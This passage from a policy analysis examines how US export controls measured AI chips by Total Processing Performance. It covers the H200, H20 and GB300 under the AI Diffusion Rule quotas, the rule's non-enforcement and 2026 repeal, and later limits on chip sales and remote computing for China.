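The first four chips have the same 16-bit total because each reaches its highest rating at 16 bits. So for 16-bit training, TPP worked as the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) needed, at least on paper. The other columns vary much more.

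### More memory at no extra cost in TPP

According to the Institute for Progress, the H200 has the same processor as the H100 but six stacks of newer memory instead of five of the older kind. This raises its memory bandwidth by 43 percent, from 3.35 to 4.8 terabytes a second, and leaves its TPP unchanged.

Memory bandwidth matters most when a model writes text, because the chip has to read the model's weights from memory for each new token. The weights of a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, take up 70 gigabytes. An H100 can read them about 48 times a second, so a single user gets at most about 48 tokens a second. On an H200 the limit is about 69. On both chips the arithmetic units are idle most of the time.

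In practice, a chip serves many users each time it reads through the model's weights, and with enough users, arithmetic rather than memory bandwidth limits its speed. The H200's advantage over the H100 can then be smaller than 43 percent. But the H200 also has 141 gigabytes of memory to the H100's 80, which leaves more room for users' conversations.

A country that chose H200s would have had 72 petabytes a second more memory bandwidth than one that chose H100s. The country with H100s would have needed another 21,600 of them, or about 342 million TPP, to make up the difference. The same is true of AMD's chips. Lockwood describes the MI325X as a "memory bump" to the earlier MI300X, with the same arithmetic speed.

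BIS had put export controls on high-bandwidth memory in December 2024, and in the preamble to the AI Diffusion Rule it called this memory critical to training and running AI at scale. It would probably argue that the quotas were about training large models, which depends more on arithmetic. That is reasonable, but the quotas also limit how many users a country can serve and how many AI agents it can run, and they do so rather unevenly.

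Analysts who convert chips by TPP have the same problem. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, converts Huawei's chips into "H200-equivalents" by TPP. By that method, an H200-equivalent equals an H100-equivalent, because the conversion doesn't count the H200's main selling point, its larger and faster memory.

### Quota spent on 4-bit speed

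The GB300 is the only chip in the table that gives a country less 16-bit speed for the same quota. Nvidia raised its 4-bit speed to 15,000 trillion operations a second, 50% more than the B200's, but left its 16-bit speed at 2,500 trillion. Its TPP is therefore 60,000 at 4 bits and 40,000 at 8 or 16 bits, and BIS would have counted the higher figure.

A 4-bit number can take only 16 different values. That is often good enough for running a finished model, but training makes many tiny adjustments, so developers have mostly trained at 16 or 8 bits. At those precisions, a country that filled its quota with GB300s would have had a third less computing speed than one that bought H100s. For 16-bit training at 40 percent utilisation, as assumed earlier, it would have needed 88 days instead of 59 to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

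How much this matters depends on how quickly developers learn to train with 4-bit numbers. Developers rarely publish how much of their training uses them. If most training did, the GB300's rating would be fair and the H100's would look too high.

Rating every chip at 16 bits would have avoided this problem but created a worse one. A manufacturer could have designed a chip that was slow at 16 bits and very fast at 8, and sold it with a low rating to developers who train at 8 bits. BIS closes that loophole by counting the highest value, but this sometimes counts speed that buyers can't use against the quota.

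It also gives manufacturers a reason to disable some of that speed. A GB300 limited to 10,000 trillion operations a second at 4 bits would be rated at 40,000 TPP, and a country could have bought 19,750 of them instead of 13,166. Each would have kept its full speed at 8 and 16 bits.

### Chips that used no quota

Nvidia designed the H20 for China, to stay below the export thresholds of October 2023. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's latest regulation-compliant H20 GPU for China has been delayed* gives its TPP as 2,368, about 15 percent of an H100's, and TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024) gives its performance density as 2.9. The H20 did not count toward the quotas, which covered only chips in the top category, 3A090.a. It was also outside the lower category, for which it would have needed a TPP of at least 2,400 or a performance density of at least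 3.2.

The H20 has 4 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth, 19 percent more than the H100. *Nvidia's New China AI Chips* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023) reported that one of these chips was over 20 percent faster than the H100 at running language models. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* reports a similar gain in the H20's peak token output, and a 25 percent shorter wait between tokens when the chip serves few users at once. Those gains are close to the difference in bandwidth.

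A country could have filled its quota with H100s and then bought 50,000 H20s. Its memory bandwidth would have risen from 167 to 367 petabytes a second, while its official total would have stayed at 790 million TPP.

The difference in chip count was less useful for training. A buyer would have needed about 333,600 H20s to match the 16-bit speed of a full quota of 50,000 H100s, and the H20 cluster would have required many more servers and cables and more electricity. The quota would still have allowed a buyer to build it.

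The H20 is far below the line, but the line also made a big difference to chips close to it. Nvidia's older A100 has a TPP of 4,992, so it counted toward the quota. A version 4 percent slower would have a TPP of about 4,790. Its processor measures 826 square millimetres, so its performance density would be about 5.8, just under the limit of 5.92. A country could have imported any number of these slower A100s without using its quota.

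Designers can also do better than slowing an existing chip. *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions*, a study of designs that comply with the US limits, found that the best ones generated text 27 percent faster than a restricted baseline chip. They were only 4 percent faster at processing the prompt, a step that depends more on arithmetic. That is roughly what one would expect when a rule limits arithmetic speed and designers look for improvements elsewhere.

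### Fewer chips as chips get faster

A fixed TPP total covers fewer chips with each new generation. CSIS made this one of its main points about the quotas, estimating that the same country allocation would cover about 50,000 H100s, 21,987 B200s, 13,192 GB300s or 6,373 "2027 equivalents".

CSIS took its conversions from SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*. It did not print the chip ratings behind them, but they can be calculated from its figures for the largest company quota. Dividing 5,064,000,000 TPP by 140,666 B200s gives 36,000 per chip, and dividing by 84,400 GB300s gives 60,000. For the last step, CSIS used Epoch AI's finding that AI hardware performance had doubled every 1.9 years. At that rate, performance grows by a factor of 2.07 in two years, and 13,192 divided by 2.07 is about 6,373.

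CSIS's arithmetic is mostly right. It started the country series from a round 50,000 H100s instead of its figure of 49,901, which changes the results by 0.2 percent. For small orders, it lists 742 B200s where its method gives 747, which is probably a typing error.

The bigger problem is that the steps use ratings taken at different precisions. A rating of 36,000 matches the lower set of published 8-bit and 16-bit speeds for the B200, while 60,000 is the GB300's rating at 4 bits. Most of the apparent 40 percent drop between the two chips therefore comes from 4-bit arithmetic. At 8 or 16 bits, the GB300 is only about 11 percent faster than a B200 rated at 36,000.

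CSIS then applied the growth trend to the 4-bit rating without saying which bit length the trend referred to. If 16-bit speed followed the trend but 4-bit speed grew more slowly, until the 4-bit rating was no longer higher, a 2027 chip would have a TPP of about 83,000 and the quota would cover about 9,500 of them. The figure of 6,373 is right if 4-bit speed stays as far ahead of 16-bit speed as it is in the GB300. But a wide range of figures is possible, and CSIS warned that future chips might improve faster or slower than projected.

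CSIS also overstated the effect of the shrinking chip numbers when it wrote that they would limit "the compute available" to capped countries in practice. The 6,373 chips allowed in 2027 would have the same total TPP as 50,000 H100s, and would need less space and fewer cables. A country would lose out only through the lower memory bandwidth and lower 16-bit speed for the same TPP shown in the table, or by falling further behind countries without a quota. It also could have used its whole quota in 2025 instead of waiting for the 2027 chips.

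The number of chips does matter for sharing them out, because the newest ones come in large units. A GB300 rack has 72 GPUs totaling 4.32 million TPP. A country's whole quota would have covered 182 of these racks, and the limit for small orders would have covered six. A single rack would have exceeded the 3.2 million TPP threshold for advance notice, so an exporter would have had to notify BIS before shipping even one to a university.

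The threshold for counting a chip was also fixed, while general-purpose processors were getting faster. *A Growing Yard*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), pointed out that these processors would need an export licence once their performance exceeded the thresholds, though BIS had apparently not meant to control them. Under the quotas, a data centre processor that crossed the 3A090.a threshold would also have counted against a country's TPP quota.

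### What the sum leaves out

Two groups of chips with the same aggregate TPP can differ greatly in their combined performance, partly because of the network that connects them. Training a large model means splitting it across thousands of chips, which constantly exchange results. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* treats the speed of this exchange as a crucial part of performance, alongside memory bandwidth.

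The connections vary even among Nvidia's products. The H100 for large servers can exchange 900 gigabytes a second with other GPUs, while the plug-in card version can exchange 600. NVIDIA (2025) describes a Blackwell rack that links 72 GPUs so that they act as one, and advertises 30 times faster output from very large models. That is a marketing figure, and part of the gain comes from the chips themselves. But each GPU in the rack has only about 2.5 times the TPP of an H100, and removing the connections would not change its TPP.

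A chip's useful output also depends on software, which TPP does not reflect because it is a theoretical peak. By TPP, AMD's MI325X counts as 1.3 H100s, but a developer that relies on CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, may get much less than that until its engineers have adapted its programs to AMD's chips.

Location doesn't affect the total either. Five hundred university machine rooms with 100 H100s each would use as much quota as one cluster of 50,000, but training one very large model across them would be impractical.

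BIS did ask about these things elsewhere in the same rule. Exporters could use a notification process to send weaker chips to arms-embargoed countries, and BIS changed it to require information on the chips' memory bandwidth, whether the buyer would combine them into a cluster, and the finished cluster's aggregate TPP. Exporters also had to say whether outsiders would use the cluster through a cloud service. BIS could have put the same questions on licence applications for capped countries and reserved the tightest limits for large clusters. That would have made the quotas harder to administer, since buyers can rearrange their chips after delivery.

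### Counting something else

BIS could have set the quotas in another unit. One way to compare units is to express the 49,924 H100s that the country quota covers, at 15,824 TPP each, in each unit and calculate how many GB300s the same limit would allow.

| Unit | Limit equal to the H100s | Number of GB300s | Their 16-bit speed (10<sup>18</sup> operations a second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 790 million | 13,200 | 32.9 |
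| Memory bandwidth | 167 petabytes a second | 20,900 | 52.3 |
| Power | 35 megawatts | 25,000 | 62.4 |
| Number of chips | 49,900 | 49,900 | 125 |

A chip count would be the easiest quota for exporters and the public to understand, but also the easiest to get around. Buyers would choose the most powerful chip available, and manufacturers would make each chip bigger. A B200 already combines two large processors in one package. Even "50,000 H100s" is ambiguous, because the country quota would have covered about 65,000 of the plug-in version, which has a TPP of about 12,100.

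**TPP** is nearly as easy to check at the time of sale, because an official can calculate it from the purchase order and the data sheet. But the speed used in the calculation comes from the manufacturer. Under the technical notes to the US control list, it is "assumed to be the highest value the manufacturer claims" in its published material (January 2026 copy, posted online by the logistics company Gomsa, 2026). Manufacturers have some freedom in how they calculate that value. CSET found that a quarter of the performance gain between two generations of a Huawei AI chip seemed to come from a change in how Huawei calculated peak speed. The quotas didn't count Huawei's chips, but a US company could have had a reason to publish a lower speed if that let it sell more chips.

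**Memory bandwidth** is also on the data sheet, and a quota based on it would have caught the H20, but it is hard to decide which memory to count. *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI* gives the example of a chip from the company Groq that has no high-bandwidth memory. It keeps its data on the processor itself and can move 150 terabytes a second. If BIS had counted only high-bandwidth memory, the chip would have used no quota. If it had counted all memory, each chip would have used as much quota as 45 H100s, even though it can hold only a small part of a large model.

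Bandwidth also grows more slowly than arithmetic speed. Epoch AI puts bandwidth growth at about 13 percent a year for chips made outside China, while arithmetic speed doubles every 1.9 years, or grows about 44 percent a year. A fixed bandwidth quota would therefore have allowed more training every year.

Inspectors can check **power** long after the sale, from electricity meters or the size of the grid connection. A power limit would also have covered everything in the building, including H20s. But a country could have gained computing power under the same limit just by replacing old chips with more efficient ones. The limit is awkward to apply at the border, because a chip in its box uses no power and its maximum depends partly on its settings. Nvidia, for example, describes the H100's 700 watts as "configurable". And a meter can't distinguish AI chips from other servers, such as a bank's.

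Every invoice states an amount of **money**, and better chips usually cost more, so a limit in dollars would have adjusted to new designs without a technical definition. But prices also change for reasons unrelated to performance. SemiAnalysis wrote in January 2025 that H100 prices were "tanking". In *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), the Institute for Progress found H200s on offer to Chinese buyers at about $27,000 and on US online markets for $30,000 to $34,000, with private discounts for large customers. At the lowest of these prices, a fixed budget buys 26 percent more chips than at the highest. A seller could also have undercharged for the chips and overcharged for the cables, software and support.

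The US government has since made investment a condition of chip sales. In one deal, the United Arab Emirates had to invest a dollar in American infrastructure for every dollar it spent on its own, according to Tom's Hardware's *New Commerce Department AI export rules could be seismic change for CSPs*. This condition does not limit how many chips a rich country can buy.

TPP was probably the best single unit available for a rule about training. A manufacturer can easily change a chip's price, power setting or number of processors per package, but it can't make the chip much better at training without raising its peak arithmetic speed. The H20 showed how much a manufacturer could still improve everything else under a TPP limit. In January 2026, BIS added a second limit, on memory bandwidth, for some chips. This makes such improvements harder, because a chip has to be slow at both arithmetic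 and reading from memory to stay under both limits.

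## Enforcement dropped in May 2025, repeal in November 2026

Exporters never had to follow the quotas. On 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance deadline, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule and had told its enforcement staff not to enforce it. The department promised one regulation to formalize the repeal and another to replace the rule, but gave no date for either.

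The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) argued in its press release, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), that the rule would have "stifled American innovation", burdened companies with new requirements, and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Jeffery Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, called the Biden administration's AI policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive". American AI companies and allied governments had made similar complaints, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance*.

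These are reasons to change the rule, but not necessarily to abolish it. BIS could have answered much of the diplomatic complaint by moving countries such as Poland and Switzerland into the allied group, and some of the business complaint by raising the 7 percent limit for American companies. The officials did not discuss whether very large clusters in capped countries were dangerous, although that concern was the main reason for the quotas.

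They still pursued the rule's other aim of stopping chips and computing power from reaching China. On the same day, BIS issued guidance on the risks of using Huawei's Ascend chips, on letting Chinese AI models train or run on American chips, and on how companies could spot attempts to divert chips. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* described the combined result as more checks for companies and more open cooperation with countries that the rule would have limited.

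The best argument for keeping the quotas was that they capped licensed sales even where, as CSIS had noted, the US could not police every buyer. But once a country had reached its total, BIS would have refused honest buyers too.

In an investment newsletter, *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, Gayed (2026) calls the system central planning and argues that it drove allied governments to negotiate with non-US hardware suppliers. Oracle and Microsoft had warned that the limits would help China. BIS dropped the security standards as well as the limits, which went further than Microsoft had asked, and rejected Anthropic's request to strengthen the framework.

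### Still in the printed regulations

A press release can't amend a regulation, so the quotas stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations, the official compilation of US rules. CustomsMobile, a website that reprints the Code, still had the 25, 7 and 50 percent limits for universal validated end users in a copy last checked on 26 August 2026.

Commerce also described its action inconsistently. It "announced" a rescission in the web version of the press release and "initiated" one in the PDF. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, noted the difference in its legal decision of 12 May 2026, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*. Senator Elizabeth Warren had asked for the decision in November 2025, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

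Warren asked whether the press release counted as a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act. Under that law, agencies must send each new rule to both houses of Congress and to the head of GAO before it can take effect. Congress then has 60 days to use a special procedure to strike the rule down. Commerce argued that it had only announced the start of a process and told the public how it meant to use its discretion.

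GAO accepted this argument for the planned repeal but not for the order to stop enforcement. Commerce had not yet taken the steps needed for a repeal, so there was nothing final to review. But it had already given the order, which applied to everyone, without presenting it as a draft or asking for comments. In practice, the order also meant that companies no longer needed the new licences or had to file the new reports. GAO therefore concluded that the non-enforcement policy was itself a rule that Commerce should have sent to Congress.

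The decision had little practical effect. GAO can't force an agency to comply, and Pillsbury reported that BIS had neither submitted the press release nor indicated whether it would. But GAO made clear that the AI Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect. An exporter that sent 5,000 H100s to a Brazilian company without a licence in late 2025 was breaking a regulation and relying on Commerce's promise not to enforce it, which Commerce could have withdrawn.

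### Chinese-owned companies outside China

The non-enforcement policy also seemed to lift a restriction that was older than the quotas. This happened in three steps:

1. From 17 November 2023, exporters needed a licence to sell advanced AI chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in an arms-embargoed country or Macau, wherever the company itself was. The Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese firm was covered.
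2. In January 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule introduced a licence requirement for the whole world. BIS moved the 2023 restriction on top-category chips into the section containing this new requirement.
3. In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.

Read literally, the announcement also suspended the 2023 restriction. BIS had moved that restriction for the top category of chips, 3A090.a, but not for the weaker chips in 3A090.b, so the Malaysian subsidiary would, oddly, have needed a licence for the weaker chips but not for H100s.

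BIS rejected this reading on 31 May 2026 in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*. It wrote that exporters still needed licences for Chinese-owned buyers, because that restriction predated the AI Diffusion Rule, and that the non-enforcement policy applied only to other buyers. *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, also describes the 2023 requirement as "fully in force".

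That is a sensible account of what BIS probably intended, but BIS had not made this exception in its announcement, and GAO had called the policy "blanket" less than three weeks before the guidance came out. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau Headquartered* (2026), BIS issued the guidance in response to confusion in the industry.

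It is unclear how many chips Chinese-owned companies bought in the meantime. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that Trump administration officials disputed whether there had been a gap. It puts the possible gap at 18 months, but only twelve and a half months passed between the announcement and the guidance. BIS told genuine data centre operators that, "until further notice", the guidance did not require them to stop using or servicing their chips, so it may have suspected that some chips had already arrived without a licence.

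### Amounts counted in GB300s

The end of enforcement left most capped countries with no limit on how many chips they could buy. Exporters still needed licences for the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, as they had before 2025, but BIS no longer had a published amount that it would normally approve, so officials decided amounts case by case. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026), a law firm's review, describes the government as increasingly using export controls as a tool of foreign policy during this period.

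In November 2025, Commerce announced approvals for the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain. They could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, most likely 35,000 each, if they met security and reporting requirements. That month, Microsoft disclosed a licence to ship the equivalent of 60,400 A100s to the Emirates, although it planned to send GB300s.

Neither announcement included a method for converting between chips, and the choice of method makes a big difference. By TPP, 60,400 A100s are equivalent to about 5,000 GB300s, but by 16-bit speed they are equivalent to about 7,500, because the GB300's TPP rating of 60,000 comes from its 4-bit speed. The method also affects the approvals for G42 and Humain, since 35,000 GB300s are equivalent to about 132,700 H100s by TPP but only 88,500 by 16-bit speed.

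Early in 2026, officials considered a general system that also used GB300s as its unit. According to press reports in March, exporters would have needed US approval to sell AI chips anywhere in the world. Orders of up to 1,000 GB300s would have had a fairly simple review. For larger orders, buyers would have needed clearance before applying for a licence. If one company wanted more than 200,000 in one country, the host government would have had to take part.

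The table compares these amounts with the old quotas, using the TPP ratings.

| Amount | GB300s | TPP | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders under the 2025 rule, one buyer per year | 448 | 26,900,000 | 1,700 |
| Draft of early 2026, simple review | 1,000 | 60,000,000 | 3,800 |
| Country allocation, 2025 to 2027 | 13,200 | 790,000,000 | 49,900 |
| Country allocation with the full increase | 26,300 | 1,580,000,000 | 99,800 |
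| Approval for G42 or Humain, November 2025 | 35,000 | 2,100,000,000 | 132,700 |
| Approved company in one country, 2027 | 84,400 | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 |
| Draft of early 2026, host government takes part | 200,000 | 12,000,000,000 | 758,300 |

G42 alone was thus approved for a third more computing power than the Emirates could have had under a doubled country allocation, and a third more than G42 could have owned there at the time as a national validated end user. But at 16 bits, 35,000 GB300s would provide only about 35 percent of the 250,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI projected by December 2026 for the Stargate site G42 was building in the Emirates.

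Like the rule that the administration had called ill-conceived, the draft required a licence worldwide and set tougher conditions for larger amounts. The main difference was that governments would have negotiated over purchases in the top tier, so a rich country could have got more than 200,000 GB300s by making a deal. Under the 2025 rule, BIS would have refused orders beyond the quotas.

BIS sent a rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation" to the White House for review on 26 February 2026. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026), a post on a blog that follows federal regulation, identifies it as the successor to the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS had said in the government's list of planned regulations that it would rescind "portions" of the old rule and create a "more streamlined framework". But BIS withdrew the new rule on 13 March, according to the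 same blog's *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

The timing suggests this was the draft with the GB300 tiers, though the title doesn't confirm it. Two months later, GAO wrote that it knew of no steps towards a formal repeal, but BIS had already started and abandoned one attempt.

### The formal repeal

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) repealed most of the framework and took effect on 19 November 2026. Its main purpose was to restrict chips for foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, with a limit of 12 million aggregate TPP. In its press release, BIS (2026) unusually described its own rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

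According to Gayed, BIS removed:

- the worldwide licence requirement and the country quotas
- the exception for listed allies, along with the list itself
- the low-volume exception
- the control on model weights, including weights produced abroad.

Gayed writes in one place that BIS removed the caps on approved data centre companies and in another that it removed the whole data centre programme. If BIS removed the whole programme, it went further than undoing the AI Diffusion Rule, because it had opened the programme in October 2024, before the rule.

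BIS wrote that the AI Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced". That is true of the quotas. But when BIS told exporters in its May guidance that they still needed licences for Chinese-owned companies, it had relied on the section that the rule had rewritten.

BIS kept two parts of the 2025 rule, according to Morrison Foerster: the exception for chips in manufacturing or storage, and the worldwide reach of US controls over foreign-made chips.

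The second is essential to the new restrictions, because without it factories in Taiwan could ship Nvidia's chips straight to data centres in Malaysia without a US licence.

Morrison Foerster also writes that the repeal ended uncertainty about which parts of the 2025 framework were still valid, since some of them codified earlier BIS guidance. Until then, exporters had to work out for themselves which of these parts BIS still meant to apply.

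### Licences for five countries

The new rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS gave no amount for any of the five in its summary of the requirement. Gayed, who says he read all 30 pages of the rule, says it replaces quotas with requirements for particular destinations. The only computing limit he mentions is the one on data centres serving companies from arms-embargoed countries and Macau.

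This table compares the treatment of several H100 buyers, assuming none of them rents computing power to Chinese companies. The middle column describes what happened in practice while the quotas were still in the regulations.

| Buyer | Under the quotas | May 2025 to November 2026 | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian cloud company, 20,000 chips | Licence, counted against India's allocation | No licence | No licence |
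| Malaysian cloud company, 20,000 chips | Licence, counted against Malaysia's allocation | No licence | Licence |
| Malaysian university, 8 chips | Low-volume exception | No licence | Licence |
| Emirati cloud company, 20,000 chips | Licence, counted against the Emirates' allocation | Licence | Licence |
| American company's data centre in Malaysia | Licence, or the company's own quota if approved | No licence | No licence if the exporter reports the shipment |
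| Japanese company's data centre in Malaysia | Licence, or the company's own quota if approved | No licence | Licence |

For a large Malaysian company, the new requirement could be stricter or more generous than the quota, because BIS might license far more or far less than 790 million TPP for the country. A small buyer is more clearly worse off without the low-volume exception.

Singapore responded on 16 November, three days before the rule took effect. A government spokesperson called the country "a trusted international business hub" with a strong rule of law (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*), and said it did not condone companies using their connection with Singapore to get around other countries' laws. The government said it was discussing the details with the US authorities. Singapore's prosecutors had already brought the $390 million server case that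 Anthropic cited in its comment. That case supports both governments' positions, since it suggests that chips were passing through Singapore and that Singapore was trying to stop them.

BIS justified its choice of countries by citing a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Targeting these countries is more precise than a uniform quota, but smugglers can move to a sixth country, where the quotas would also have limited licensed sales. BIS anticipated this by letting the Commerce Secretary add countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. It also warned that governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a lower status in the US export control system.

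The exemption for American companies lets Oracle install as much computing power as it likes in Malaysia, where CSIS had expected it to exceed the old 7 percent limit. Exporters must report the shipments, and the data centres must not rent too much computing power to Chinese companies. The first monthly reports were due on 1 December, according to Gayed.

Japanese and French companies don't get this exemption, even though BIS counted both countries among its most trusted partners in 2025. BIS may have more influence over an American parent company than over a foreign one, which would be a security reason for the difference. But the exemption also gives American cloud companies an advantage over their competitors in five growing markets, and Gayed recommends the rule to investors partly for that reason.

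## Two later limits on computing power for China

China had no quota under the AI Diffusion Rule because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would normally refuse a licence to send any top-category chip there. In 2026, BIS issued two rules that set numerical limits for China. Under the January rule, exporters can apply to sell some chips to China, up to half the amount sold in the United States. The November rule, which also repealed the quotas, limits how much computing power a foreign data centre can provide to Chinese companies without a licence.

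### Half of American sales

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for China and Macau with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. BIS gave Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The H200 is well below both limits, at 15,824 TPP and 4,800 gigabytes a second. The MI325X is just below them, at 20,800 TPP and 6,000 gigabytes a second, so BIS probably chose the limits to fit it. Nvidia's B200, at 40,000 TPP, is far above the TPP limit.

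The bandwidth limit counts only bandwidth to DRAM, the memory chips outside the processor. A chip like Groq's, which keeps its data on the processor, would have little or no bandwidth by this definition.

In its summary of the rule, BIS also says the chip must already have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out, but the regulation itself has no such condition. Under the regulation alone, Nvidia could design a new chip just under both limits, with about a third more arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth than the H200.

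It would have to sell that chip to Americans first, though, because BIS also limits the quantity. Under the regulation, the exporter has to show that the aggregate TPP sent to China and Macau is at most 50 percent of the aggregate TPP of the same chips shipped to American customers. The count runs from the first commercial sale to the date of the application. The preamble limits shipments to half of the "total product shipped" to customers for use in the United States, which sounds like a count of units, but the regulation is the binding text, so the limit is measured in TPP.

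Counting units and counting TPP give the same limit for a single chip model. They differ only if an exporter can pool several models in one application. If American customers had bought a million A100s, which have a TPP of 4,992, those sales would let the exporter send China 500,000 H200s if BIS counted units, but about 158,000 if it counted TPP. But the regulation refers to "the same" commodities, so BIS probably meant each model to have its own limit.

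BIS identifies a chip model by its TPP, bandwidth, memory capacity and power use. If a manufacturer slowed a chip down for China, as Nvidia did with the H20, the slower version would therefore count as a separate product with no American sales. If it was still fast enough to need a licence, its limit would be zero, because the limit is half of American sales.

The case-by-case policy covers only exports from the United States. Chips that go straight from a factory in Taiwan to China still face a presumption of denial, so exporters must first bring them into the United States. There, an independent laboratory checks a sample of each shipment, and the government collects a 25 percent import tariff on H200s and MI325Xs. According to CNAS, the tariff works as an export fee, and sending the chips through the United States may be a way around constitutional restrictions on taxing exports.

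### An estimate of nearly 900,000 chips

CNAS estimated in January how much China could buy under the 50 percent limit.

| Step | Number of chips |
|---|---|
| H100s and H200s that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025 | 4,300,000 |
| H200s among them | 2,000,000 |
| H200s sold for use in the United States, at 85 percent | 1,700,000 |
| Half of those | 850,000 |
| Total including the MI325X, in H200-equivalents | 890,000 |

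Only the first number comes directly from sales data, which Epoch AI compiled. CNAS inferred the second from the date the H200 went on sale, and each error of 100,000 chips in that number would change the limit by 42,500. The 85 percent is the American share of AI computing power outside China in early 2025. CNAS assumed that the American share of H200 sales was the same.

CNAS also assumed that the government would license only the two chips that bring in the 25 percent fee. If the government licensed every eligible model, including the H100, the total would be 2.3 million H200-equivalents. But CNAS didn't expect the limit to rise much, because American buyers had switched to newer chips.

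Together, 890,000 H200s come to 14.1 billion TPP, almost 18 times what the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed India over three years. CNAS compared this total with expected Chinese production of 390,000 H200-equivalents in 2026, which it got by averaging two forecasts that work out at roughly 230,000 and 550,000. CNAS also estimated that the total was twice the capacity of the world's largest data centre. By late November the largest site had grown, and the same total was only about 60 percent of its capacity.

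The limit is also softer than a quota. An exporter that can't certify that it is within the 50 percent goes back to a presumption of denial, and CNAS points out that the administration can approve more whenever it likes. CNAS considered the other safeguards almost entirely unenforceable:

- Exporters must certify that sales to China will not delay American orders or divert factory capacity from American buyers. But the H200 uses the same manufacturing process and packaging as Nvidia's newer chips, and the head of TSMC, which makes them, had described advanced capacity as "about three times short" of demand.
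- Exporters must obtain a description of how the Chinese buyer screens its own cloud customers, and a list of intended remote users from China and seven other places. CNAS thought it unrealistic to expect a company such as Alibaba to report customers against the wishes of the Communist Party.

The number of H200s China received depended on Beijing as well as on American approval. In January, according to CNAS, Chinese customs officials reportedly told agents that H200s could not enter the country, and the government told technology companies to buy them only if necessary.

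Later figures cover a broader group of chips. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary of the research firm's work, reports the firm's finding that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China by early December. At 10.2 kilowatts for a server with eight H100s, that would equal about 1.2 million H100s, or fewer if the 1.5 gigawatts includes cooling. This is a total for restricted chips, not a count of licensed H200s, but if it is roughly right, China had obtained more computing power in restricted chips than CNAS's entire estimate.

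### From owning chips to renting them

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy advanced chips could legally rent them abroad. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this to a January 2009 advisory opinion in which BIS concluded that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to export controls. BIS reaffirmed the opinion in 2014.

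BIS put the new control on the chips rather than abandon that position outright. A company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it knows they are for a data centre providing more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in an arms-embargoed country or Macau.

BIS reviews these applications case by case, so a data centre may exceed 12 million TPP with permission, unlike a buyer under the 2025 quotas.

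The limit allows the following amounts, using the earlier assumptions of 16-bit training, 40 percent utilisation and a 90-day run.

| Chip | TPP of each | Number within the limit | Operations in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,824 | 758 | 2.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| B200 | 40,000 | 300 | 2.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| GB300 | 60,000 | 200 | 1.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> |

That is enough for 94 H100 servers with eight chips each, or two GB300 racks with 72 GPUs each. A third rack would bring the total to 12.96 million TPP. The H100 servers would draw about a megawatt, and their chips would cost about $18 million at the price Anthropic used in 2025.

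The limit of 12 million TPP equals exactly 200 GB300s or 300 B200s, so officials may have started from a number of newer chips, as they did with H100s in 2025. But 12 million is a round number anyway, so this evidence is much weaker.

The new limit for training is less than half of what one small buyer in a capped country could have received each year without a licence. A Chinese company with 758 H100s would need more than ten years to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but only about five months to match the chip-hours used to train DeepSeek-V3.

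The 2025 quotas mostly counted chips by the country they went to, while the new limit counts the computing power available to a class of customer. If a data centre in Malaysia rents all of its 2,000 H100s to a Japanese bank, its total under the November rule is zero. If ByteDance then takes over the lease, the total becomes 31.6 million TPP, even though the chips have not moved. BIS could check the old totals against purchase orders and data sheets, but to check the new one it needs customer contracts, ownership records and perhaps logs of who used which chip.

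### What counts towards the 12 million

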